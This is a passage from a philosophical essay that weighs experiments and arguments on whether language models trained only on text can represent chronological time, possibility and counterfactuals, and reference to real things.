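Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also tested ordering directly, with a design that addresses the worry about memorised dates. They first asked the model for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly. Then they shuffled lists of these events and asked the model to put them in chronological order, with 20 trials at each list length. The table below gives GPT-4.1's results for twentieth-century events. Its last column converts Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings, into the approximate share of pairs in the right order, (1 + τ)/2.

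| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 94% |
| 100 | 0% | 83% |

Up to 20 events, the steep drop in the middle column is roughly what a steady rate of small errors would produce. A list of ten contains 45 pairs, and if each pair independently had a 94% chance of being in the right order, only about 6% of such lists would be perfect. Few people could order 20 random events from one century without a mistake either.

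GPT-4.1 ordered random selections of 20 presidents less accurately than the complete set of 43, which suggests that it was partly reciting a familiar list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "extended thinking" switched on and GPT-5 at medium or high effort, which could both write out intermediate reasoning, put every list of presidents in perfect order, whatever its length. In one trial, Claude first listed the presidents' terms of office in its reasoning and then sorted the names by date. With thinking switched off, Claude made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4.1.

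Ackermann and Emanuilov count written-out reasoning as scaffolding, along with retrieval and tools. That seems wrong here, because Claude didn't look anything up. The dates and the method of comparing them came from the network. A historian who jots down dates before answering doesn't show that she lacks a sense of chronology. The result is also limited because all these models had been through post-training, which may have taught them to check dates.

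Researchers have also looked for chronological order inside models. Years are awkward to study because some that are close in time, such as 1998 and 1999, are also spelled alike, while others, such as 1999 and 2000, are not. *The Other Mind* (2025) used a model's activations for about 500,000 pairs of years to train probes for several kinds of distance, including distance from a reference point. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a stricter test of whether the years from 1990 to 2024 lie along a single direction, in five languages and three date formats.

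*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) gives a reason not to read too much into such directions. It used texts of known date to define a direction from earlier to later, then placed other texts along it. This worked well for dates between the known ones but failed for dates outside their range. The study concludes that the models had learned a local order based on changing subject matter, without a general time axis.

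Training can also leave a model with information about another kind of order, the order in which it was trained on facts. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six sets of facts in sequence. A probe could tell facts learned in the earliest stage from those learned in the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not seen. No sentence in the training data stated this order, so the learning process can add temporal information that the text lacks, contrary to the unstated assumption behind premise 4. But training order need not match historical order, since a model may well be trained on text about Galileo before text about Aristotle.

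### Facts that change

"Who is the prime minister?" has different correct answers at different times. Decades of training text will contain several answers, most of them true when written. Questions like this test whether a model has learned when each answer was true.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four base models, so their work bears more directly on the argument than tests of chatbots do. For each change, they compared the probabilities of the old and new holders' names after a question without a date. The old holder's name was more probable in 53% to 54% of cases.

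Sometimes a model hadn't learned the new name well enough, so Hossain and colleagues kept only the cases where it gave that name a reasonable probability after a question with a date. Between 28% and 66% of the changes met this condition, depending on the model. Among these, 4% to 10% were conflicts, in which the model favoured the old holder when the question had no date and the new holder when it had one. Putting a date before the question led the model to give the new holder in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Some success was likely, because a case counted as a conflict only if the model already favoured the new holder after a dated question.

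Their experiments on activations are more informative. They ran the model on the dated question, copied its activations at one layer and one position into a run on the undated question, and found that the answer switched in 72% to 85% of conflicts at the most effective layer. So the date had changed an internal state that determined which name the model produced. This is close to what a changing truth value requires, which is that the answer for the same office depends on the time at which it is evaluated. These base models had been trained only to predict text, so the result is evidence against the claim that text cannot teach a model to handle truth values that vary with time.

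It also casts doubt on whether the undated answer is a mistake. "Who is the chief executive?" is about the time of asking, which the base model has no way to determine. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) distinguishes temporal reasoning, which handles phrases such as "before 2019", from temporal alignment, which is giving the answer that is correct today. A model could be excellent at temporal reasoning and still have no means of achieving temporal alignment.

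Any test of alignment also needs facts that stayed the same, because otherwise a model could score well by answering as if every fact had changed. *ViAdminShift* (2026) covers both kinds of fact by using Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed many local units at once and left others untouched.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that a model's activations reveal whether a fact has changed since its training ended. They asked six post-trained models 3,511 questions about coaches, owners, chairs and heads of government. In one example, a Llama 2 model whose training data ended in September 2022 named Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. A probe trained on such cases scored changed facts higher than unchanged ones 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on the model's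 uncertainty stayed near 50%.

The training data can't have included a change that hadn't happened yet, so the probe must be using something else. It may partly have learned which kinds of fact tend not to last, since football clubs, for example, replace coaches more often than companies change owners. To guard against some other explanations, Elbadry and colleagues removed questions about years before the cutoff and gave identical questions to pairs of models, one trained before a change and one after. The probe almost always scored the older model higher, but the difference could also reflect which model had been trained on any text about the period. The direction they found also has too little effect in normal use to alter the answer. Millière and Buckner's criterion for representation requires the system to use the information, so the direction would not yet count as representing that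 the model's knowledge is out of date.

### What year a model takes it to be

*LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the point where a model's knowledge ends by asking 1,713 questions about dated news and checking when accuracy drops. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures, in two ways, which year a model treats as the present.

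The first way uses tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2045 there" with "will". The implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are together more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. For two models, van Adrichem and colleagues also counted which verbs follow which years in part of the training text, and the counts gave similar dates. So text gives a model a boundary between past and future. In one model, the researchers could shift the tense by replacing its internal representation of the year with that of another year.

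However, the boundary marks the end of the corpus. A model whose data stops in 2023 places both 2025 and 2045 after it. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about whether "There will be a sea-fight tomorrow" is already true or false, and C. S. Peirce held that only the past and present are actual, while the future consists of possibilities. But for someone using the model in 2026, the events of 2025 are as settled as those of 1960, and they are just missing from the model's data.

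Asking for the current year directly gave a different picture. Before post-training, one small model's answers to ten versions of the question averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example answers it gave 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, it answered 2223. They then fine-tuned a version with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that stated the current year, and tested it with other years:

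| Year in the prompt | Year the model states | Year its verbs imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

Over 351 target years, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied the right year only 1.7% of the time. When told that it is 2058, the model repeats 2058 but still writes about 2040 as the future. Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year in the prompt, and its verbs matched that year exactly for 53.3% of the years, compared with only 1.1% for the 9-billion-parameter version. The tense test is hard when the target is 1988, because the model has read thousands of reports about the 1990s in the past tense, and a person pretending to live in 1988 would slip too. But this doesn't explain the errors when the target is 2058.

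### A date in the prompt, a clock and a newspaper

A woman recovering from a long illness has lost count of the days, and a nurse hands her a newspaper dated Tuesday 6 October 2026. The newspaper gives her only a line of print, just as a prompt gives a model a line of text. She learns today's date from it because she believes it is today's paper. If she had found the same paper lining a drawer, she could not have learned today's date from it. Her belief contains the word "today", which Perry said no description could replace. Jane's watch likewise helps her because she takes it to show the present time.

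So a date in the prompt can indicate the present even though it is a sentence. The corpus contains many sentences like "Today is Tuesday", and a model that treated them all as current would be confused. It has to give one of them a special role, as the patient does with the fresh newspaper. Fine-tuning can teach this. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a model with a dated system prompt, and it stated the right year far more often than a similar model without that training, which was right 50.7% of the time.

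Once she knows the date, the patient works out how long she has been in hospital, wonders whether the bridge has reopened, and stops assuming that the prime minister she remembers is still in office. By evening she knows that several more hours have passed. A model that could repeat the date but drew no such conclusions would have learned only a sentence. If the model also used the date to choose tenses, calculate people's ages and decide how far to trust what it had read about office holders, its grasp of the date would be hard to distinguish from the patient's, apart from her sense of the hours going by. The results on tense suggest that the small models tested so far are closer to the model that only repeats the date, and that larger ones vary.

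A date written in the prompt is wrong if the user returns to the conversation a week later, but a clock tool gives a new reading each time the model consults it. A system that checked the clock every minute and messaged the professor at noon would have a state that changed at the right moment and led to the right action. Between readings, though, it would have no more information about the time than the patient does while she is asleep, and it would need to determine when a reading was old enough to check again.

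A defender of the argument may say that the patient learned what "now" means by living through one moment after another, while the model learned it by reading. That is a difference in how they learned the rule. To support premise 3, the defender would have to identify a difference in the rule itself, such as a use of "now" that the patient gets right and that no amount of dated text could teach.

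## Modality: possibility, necessity and counterfactuals

A woman hears a crash from the next room, where she left a glass on the table, and thinks, "The glass may have broken." She goes in and finds a broken plate and the glass intact. When she picks the glass up, it slips, and she catches it just above the stone floor. She can't now say that the glass may have broken, because she is holding it unbroken. But it could have broken, and it would have if she hadn't caught it.

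When she heard the crash, she thought the glass might have broken. That was an epistemic possibility, something that may be so for all a person knows, and she ruled it out by looking. The glass could have broken even though it didn't. This is a metaphysical possibility, a way things could have been whatever anyone knows. The claim that the glass would have broken if she had dropped it is a counterfactual. On the account that Stalnaker and Lewis developed, it is true if the glass breaks in the worlds where she drops it that are most like the actual world. Worlds where a mattress covers the floor are less like the actual one, so they don't count.

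According to premise 2, sentences are true or false in circumstances that differ in time and in how things could be. The premise concerns metaphysical possibility, so world w2, in which the crew repairs the bridge on Monday, is a way things could have been even for people who know that the crew came on Tuesday. The premise doesn't require counterfactuals, because a system could sort all four cells of the bridge table without knowing which worlds are most like the actual one. It also doesn't require necessity, which Asher and colleagues argue language models can't learn.

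Giannakidou and Mari argue from epistemic modality, while Tiehen argues from causes and counterfactuals in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026). So even if both arguments succeed, a model might still grasp the kind of possibility that premise 2 requires.

### "Must", "may" and private belief

For Giannakidou and Mari, a speaker's choice of modal verb shows how far she commits herself. "It is raining" commits her fully. "It must be raining" is weaker and commits her only partly, because it means that she has reasons to favour rain but doesn't know. "It may be raining" means only that rain is possible. In one of their examples, a man is advertising an old Mustang whose speedometer shows 38,000 miles. He writes that the true figure must be 138,000 but that he doesn't know for sure. Someone watching the rain through a window wouldn't say "It must be raining", because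 she can see that it is.

They write the strength of such a judgement as

μ(p | C ∩ B),

where p is the proposition, C is the speaker's evidence about reality and B is her private beliefs and preferences. Two people who read the same report may give p different values because only one of them trusts the source. In their view, ChatGPT has some content C from text but no B, and nothing connects its C to reality, so its "must" only mimics a judgement.

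The lack of B matters less than this suggests. Their own account gives private preferences no role in ordinary factual statements. Someone who hates Russian novels can still truthfully report that Ariadne read *War and Peace*, and the speaker's preferences matter only in saying whether the book is a masterpiece. A system without preferences could therefore judge that it must be raining.

People can use "must" even when their evidence has no connection to reality. A reader halfway through a crime novel may conclude from the clues that the gardener must have done it, although the clues describe nothing real. If she learns that he was abroad that night, she withdraws the "must". A model that did the same with clues in its prompt would be adjusting its modal words to evidence, even though the evidence was text. In February 2024, Giannakidou and Mari also wrote that there is "absolutely no evidence"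 that ChatGPT forms the kind of representations that would let it tell the actual from the possible. Several later experiments bear on this claim.

### Pearl's ladder

The philosopher Tiehen argues that language models can't perform speech acts such as assertion. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that they can't learn causal relations. Pearl arranges questions about the world on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y when one observes x. The middle rung is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone brings x about. The top rung is the counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

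Tiehen illustrates the gap between the lower two rungs with church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, rather than because prayer brings rain.

Invented figures with about the same ratio show why we can't settle the matter from the records. Suppose the church prays in half of all months, and rain follows in 60% of those months and in 35% of the others. Suppose also, under the economists' hypothesis, that it prays during every drought and at no other time.

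| Hypothesis | Chance of rain if someone makes the church pray | Chance of rain if someone stops it praying |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer brings rain | 60% | 35% |
| Drought leads to both prayer and rain | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help decide between them. In Pearl's view, any learner, human or machine, therefore needs some causal assumptions that it didn't get from such data. Standard deep learning models start without any, so they can't learn what causes what. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers disagree, but he assumes Pearl is right to work out what follows.

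If Pearl is right, a network trained on years of video from a fixed camera would have the same problem as one trained on text, because it too would have only associations to learn from. The problem is that the learner lacks a starting assumption, not that it learns from text. The argument also doesn't rule out learning about contingency. The church records include months with rain and months without, so even a learner limited to associations could find out that both happen.

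### Reports of interventions

Tiehen's description of deep learning training data as "non-causal statistical data" fits a table of prayers and rainfall but not most text. People report interventions and their results when they write that they dropped a glass and it broke, or that doctors gave a drug to half the patients, chosen by coin toss, and those patients recovered sooner. If a priest in Murcia had prayed on days chosen by lot and recorded the weather, his diary would have helped to decide between the two hypotheses. People also state causal conclusions outright, as the economists did when they published theirs.

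A defender of Tiehen's argument can answer that the model learns only that the word "broke" often follows the word "dropped", which is another association. To use the sentence as evidence about glasses, the model would need to understand that somebody did something that had an effect. Tiehen makes a similar point about definitions. Defining pain as a state with certain causes and effects could teach an AI system the word "pain", but only if the system already understood "causes".

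This answer may be right, but the result about association doesn't establish it. That result concerns records of what happened together, whereas a sentence such as "Droughts made people pray" describes a causal relation. Pearl himself allows that AI systems could get around the problem by using causal models that people supply, and textbooks contain many such models in words. Whether a network trained on them has acquired a causal model, or only sentences about causes, depends on what it can do with them in new cases.

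### Testing the dropped glass

A language model could complete "If I had dropped the glass, it would have" with "broken" just by following common patterns. Chomsky and his co-authors made a similar complaint with their example of an apple and gravity. A better test changes the circumstances. If the speaker had dropped the glass onto a mattress, it wouldn't have broken. If she had dropped it onto a mattress covered with bricks, it probably would have. Each added condition reverses the answer, so a system that had stored only a link between "dropped" and "broken" would get the mattress case wrong.

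A counterfactual question, which is at the top of Pearl's ladder, also requires the system to infer something from what actually happened. Suppose a shelf holds equal numbers of three kinds of glass that look the same.

| Kind of glass | Dropped in a towel | Dropped without a towel |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | breaks | breaks |
| Ordinary | survives | breaks |
| Toughened | survives | survives |

If a waiter takes a glass at random and drops it without a towel, the chance that it breaks is two in three. Suppose instead that he wraps one in a towel and drops it, and it breaks. It would certainly have broken without the towel too, because only a thin glass breaks in a towel. Someone who still put the chance at two in three would be ignoring the evidence that this glass was thin.

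A person who had never handled a glass could work this out from the table, because the table supplies the causal facts. A correct answer would therefore show that a system can use causal information, but not that it learned from its training text that glass is brittle. To test whether it learned such facts from text, one could leave out the table and ask about dropping an egg, a tin cup or a rubber ball.

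A system must also distinguish what would have happened from what did happen. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with reading questions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They began with 50 simple questions and replaced the real people and things with invented ones, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. If the text is "Zorg is a stew", the answer to "What is Zorg?" is "a stew". But "If Zorg were a stew…" and "Zorg could have been a stew" don't answer the question, and the researchers told the models to reply "None" in such cases. The models handled plain statements and negations accurately but made many more mistakes with modal and conditional sentences.

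A model that makes this mistake is like someone who hears that the glass would have broken if the woman had dropped it, and concludes that it broke. This kind of failure is the most relevant to the argument because it confuses the actual with the merely possible. But all these models accepted negations, so they could treat a sentence as describing something that isn't so. The models date from 2023, and the mistake may partly reflect a tendency to always find an answer in the text.

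### Choosing between "may" and "must"

Anyone who understands "might" and "must" can tell what follows from sentences that contain them. For example, if Mary might not have been at the wedding, then it is false that she must have been there, because she was absent in at least one open possibility. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on inferences involving "if" and words like "might" and "must". According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), almost all the models made some basic mistakes, and their judgements about different inferences contradicted one another.

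Later tests have found similar problems. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared epistemic modals with words for obligation and permission. English uses "must" and "may" for both. Even the best models were often inconsistent about whether an obligation to do something implies permission to do it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on words such as "probably" and found that most favored either "Yes" or "No" regardless of the inference. A model that always says "Yes" gets every valid inference right, so its score on valid inferences alone would not show that it can reason with these words.

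Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used paired stories to guard against this. Someone has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box. In one story, the reader learns that it isn't in the red or green box, so it must be in the blue one. In the other, she learns only that it isn't in the red box, so it may be in the blue one. They wrote 150 stories from five templates and asked eight post-trained models to choose the right modal verb. The last column of the table shows how often each model got both stories in a pair right.

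| Model | Correct answers | Both stories correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

A model that always chose "must" would score 50% in the middle column and 0% in the last, almost exactly as Qwen2-7B did. The two columns together imply that no model got both stories wrong in more than about 2% of pairs, so nearly every mistake came from choosing the same kind of verb for both stories. Accuracy was higher overall when "must" was correct, which suggests that the models tended to overuse it. Overusing "must" is worse than overusing "may". When the toy must be in the blue box, "It may be in the blue box" is still true, but when the toy could also be in the green box,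 "It must be in the blue box" is false.

The best model fit the verb to the evidence in about nine pairs out of ten, which is hard to explain if it couldn't distinguish an open possibility from a settled conclusion. Li and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite an earlier study with similar stories in which adults scored 97% to 100% and four- and five-year-olds had a basic understanding of the words.

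### What another person thinks possible

People can also use modal words to describe what someone else considers possible. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people watched animations of a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes. They rated sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key". If the player walked away from box 3, people rated this sentence lower, since a player who thought the key might be there would probably have looked.

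Ying and colleagues compared these ratings with those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program of their own. Their program worked out which beliefs would explain the player's moves. It counted "might" as correct if the player gave something a probability of at least 20%, and "must" if the player gave it at least 95%. They chose these thresholds to fit the human ratings. The program's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.23. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people found unlikely.

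Their program also used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only to translate English sentences into logical formulas. With 36 examples and a filter that blocked ungrammatical formulas, it produced a correct or equivalent formula for 91% of the sentences, compared with 69% without the filter. So a fairly small model could usually produce the logical form of a modal sentence, while much larger ones were poor at judging whether such sentences fitted a player's behaviour. Handling modal words and working out which possibilities are open to somebody seem to be separate skills. However, the larger models also had to follow a maze, which may explain some of their errors.

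### Possible, improbable and impossible events

All these tests concern epistemic possibility or the logic of modal words. Other tests measure whether models can distinguish events that could happen from events that couldn't, which is closer to what premise 2 needs. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. For example, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable. They measured each ending's surprisal, −log P(ending | beginning), which is high when a model gives the ending a low probability.

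They tested five base models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In all five, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings. A simpler program that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate these four categories, so the base models must have learned something more general than which words occur together. Since they had trained only on text, this is evidence against premise 3, at least for physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow).

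Surprisal is a crude measure, though, because a sentence can be unlikely for many reasons. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked inside the models instead. They gave a model pairs of sentences that differed only in category, recorded its activations at the final full stop, and subtracted one set from the other. Averaging these differences gave a direction in the model's activations,

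v = average of (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along v. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as the sentences' probabilities or better. It carried over from physical impossibilities to biological ones, such as a person born with two wings. It also carried over to sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher", which contains the same words as a perfectly ordinary sentence.

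They also tested whether three of these directions could predict people's judgements. For each event, they fitted a statistical model to people's answers about the other events. Here are some of the examples they chose from Gemma 2 9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who called the event possible.

| "Someone is about to…" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People's answers |
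|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The model's output probabilities barely distinguished these events, but its activations did. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding such a direction to the activations changes what a model writes. If this is confirmed, it would help show that models meet Millière and Buckner's requirement that a system use the information it carries.

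Chomsky and his co-authors claimed, in a passage that Giannakidou and Mari quote, that such programs can't distinguish the possible from the impossible. That now looks false for events, but it isn't clear what the directions represent. The direction separating improbable from impossible events was also related to how likely, imaginable, sensible and grammatical people found a sentence, so it may track a general impression of oddness. These tests also concern kinds of events, whereas to grasp that the woman's glass could have broken, a system must treat one particular glass as whole and also as something that might not have been whole. Basmov and colleagues' reading questions come closer to testing that, and the models they used did badly on them.

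### Whether people would pass

Someone can use modal words well without grasping possibility, or grasp possibility without having the words. A test for this grasp could therefore avoid modal words. Suppose a toy is in either the green box or the blue box, and a child can make only one trip upstairs to fetch it. A system that grasps possibility should advise her to bring both boxes, or only the blue one if the green one turns out to be empty. Neither answer needs "may" or "must", but each depends on which possibilities are open. Using invented objects and unusual goals would make it harder for a model to answer by repeating advice from its training data.

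People would also make mistakes on many of these tests, so occasional mistakes don't show that a model has no grasp of possibility. Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort their phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. People agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable phrases and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but on only 63% of the impossible and 55% of the improbable ones. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that when models reason about obligations and about what may be so, the subject matter of an inference affects their judgement of its logic, as it does for people.

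The pattern of mistakes is more informative. People in Hu and colleagues' experiment mostly confused neighbouring categories, as one would expect if they judged each event and found some hard to place. A model that answers "Yes" to every inference shows no sign of judging anything. Lepori and colleagues found that models learn to separate improbable from impossible events last, and young children also struggle with that distinction.

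Even a system with a human pattern of successes and mistakes might produce that pattern in a different way from humans. Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that astronomers who put the earth at the centre predicted the planets' movements accurately. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that lasting success in prediction is a sign, but not proof, that a model has captured how things must or could behave. Anyone who thinks a successful language model has only imitated a grasp of possibility should therefore be able to describe a new case in which the imitation would fail. Pointing out that the model has never dropped a glass isn't enough, because the woman has never seen this glass break either, even if she has broken others.

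## Reference: whether words learned from text are about the world

A network trained only on text can distinguish cleaning a road from cleaning a cloud, but it has never encountered a road. Someone who thinks this matters can accept all the experimental results on time and possibility and still object that, although the network's internal states may have the right pattern, nothing makes them about roads. On this view, "road" in the network's output means something only because people read it that way. This is the general form of premise 3, that text can supply any amount of structure without supplying reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it is about.

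### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead her only to more characters, never to a horse or a stone. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, he wanted to know how symbols inside a machine could have a meaning that didn't depend on human readers. He was concerned with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A typical one is SHRDLU, from 1968, which followed English commands to move blocks around in a simulated scene. In SHRDLU the word "block" corresponded to certain simulated objects because Terry Winograd had programmed it that way.

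Language models represent tokens as vectors, which are lists of numbers. These are less arbitrary than symbols, because words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. But *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a version of Harnad's problem remains, because the contexts are also text. The paper distinguishes five meanings of "grounding", including links to the senses and to other speakers, and argues that reference is the one central to the problem.

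Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Its answers sound right, but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

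Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that Bender and Koller's octopus story is most persuasive to readers who already assume that only causal or informational links can connect words to things. He also notes that Bender and Koller were asking whether the octopus understands English. That question is separate from whether any of the octopus's internal states, or its messages, are about coconuts.

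### Swapping what the words refer to

Hilary Putnam gave a more exact reason to think that sentences alone can't fix reference. Suppose the world contains only Paris, Warsaw and the river Vistula, and a language has only the five expressions in this table. The last column gives each name a new referent and adjusts the other two expressions to match.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
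|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Warsaw |
| "Warsaw" | Warsaw | the Vistula |
| "the Vistula" | the Vistula | Paris |
| "is a city" is true of | Paris, Warsaw | Warsaw, the Vistula |
| "flows through" is true of | the Vistula and Warsaw, in that order | Paris and the Vistula, in that order |

After the swap, "Paris is a city" is about Warsaw. It is still true, because "is a city" is now true of Warsaw and the Vistula. "The Vistula is a city" is now about Paris, and it is still false, because "is a city" is no longer true of Paris. "The Vistula flows through Warsaw" is still true, because "flows through" is now true of Paris and the Vistula, in that order.

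The method works for any number of objects. Let I(a) be the thing that a name *a* ordinarily refers to, I(F) the set of things that a predicate *F* is ordinarily true of, and π the swap. The new interpretation is

I′(a) = π(I(a)) and I′(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}.

Because π never maps two objects to the same one, I′(a) is in I′(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F). Sentences built with "and", "not" and "every" therefore keep their truth values too. We can make a matching swap in every possible world and at every time. So even if a system sorted all four cells of the bridge table correctly, and every other such table, that would not settle what "bridge" refers to.

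Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related point about training in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings. If its members had written the same strings as English speakers, a model trained on them would plausibly have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. Putnam's swap shows how honest people could have written those strings, since every true sentence of English would also be true in the swapped language.

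Putnam's argument applies to people too. The sentences a woman accepts don't determine what her words refer to, and she can't solve this by adding "'Paris' refers to the city I visited", because a critic can also reinterpret "refers" and "visited". Lewis and others replied that a causal link can determine what a word refers to whether or not anyone describes the link. On that view, the visit itself can connect her word to Paris. A text-only model has made no visits, so those who think its words refer have to find another fact that rules out such reinterpretations.

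### Words with a history

One candidate for what connects words to the world is their history. Suppose that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on a web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano. She has referred to him without having met him or having any true beliefs about him, because she got his name from people who use it for him.

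Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt this example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who conclude that language models can refer in the same way. On their view, a model's inputs are more than bare shapes, because people have used these words to talk about things. This would rule out Putnam's swap. English and English* texts could contain the same letters and produce identical models, but their words would refer to different things because they have different histories.

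Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but they think reference also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the historical account, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her use doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they know of none against it.

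Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't require the intention. They propose that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system has associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the theory implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score. They add that the name has a single vector in the model, but this is true only of the initial vector. Self-attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "Muhammad" gets different vectors in a conversation about boxing and one about credit. Cappelen and Dever's theory would have to take account of these later vectors.

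Lederman and Mahowald ask how a system without intentions could produce text that refers. If the wind blows a page of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to him, although nobody meant to make them. A program that copies single words at random from a library would also produce instances of "Shakespeare" that refer to the poet. But they hold that if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together only by luck.

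For new sentences to be meaningful, some reliable process has to put their words together. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another and keeps the sentence's structure. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if no person has ever thought of it. Grammar isn't enough in general, because some grammatical sentences are nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that language models pass on "intelligibility". A sentence is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English.

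According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the English* case shows that a model isn't sensitive to intelligibility, because it would produce the same strings even if those strings meant something else. This test seems too strict. A photocopier would also produce the same page if the words meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a bigger difficulty for the copying view. Suppose a model writes a computer program, names it Bramble, and later reports that Bramble has a fault. Nobody has used "Bramble" for this program before, so the name can't inherit its reference from the training text. One possible explanation is that the model intended to name the program. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so on this view the model could have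 intentions without being conscious.

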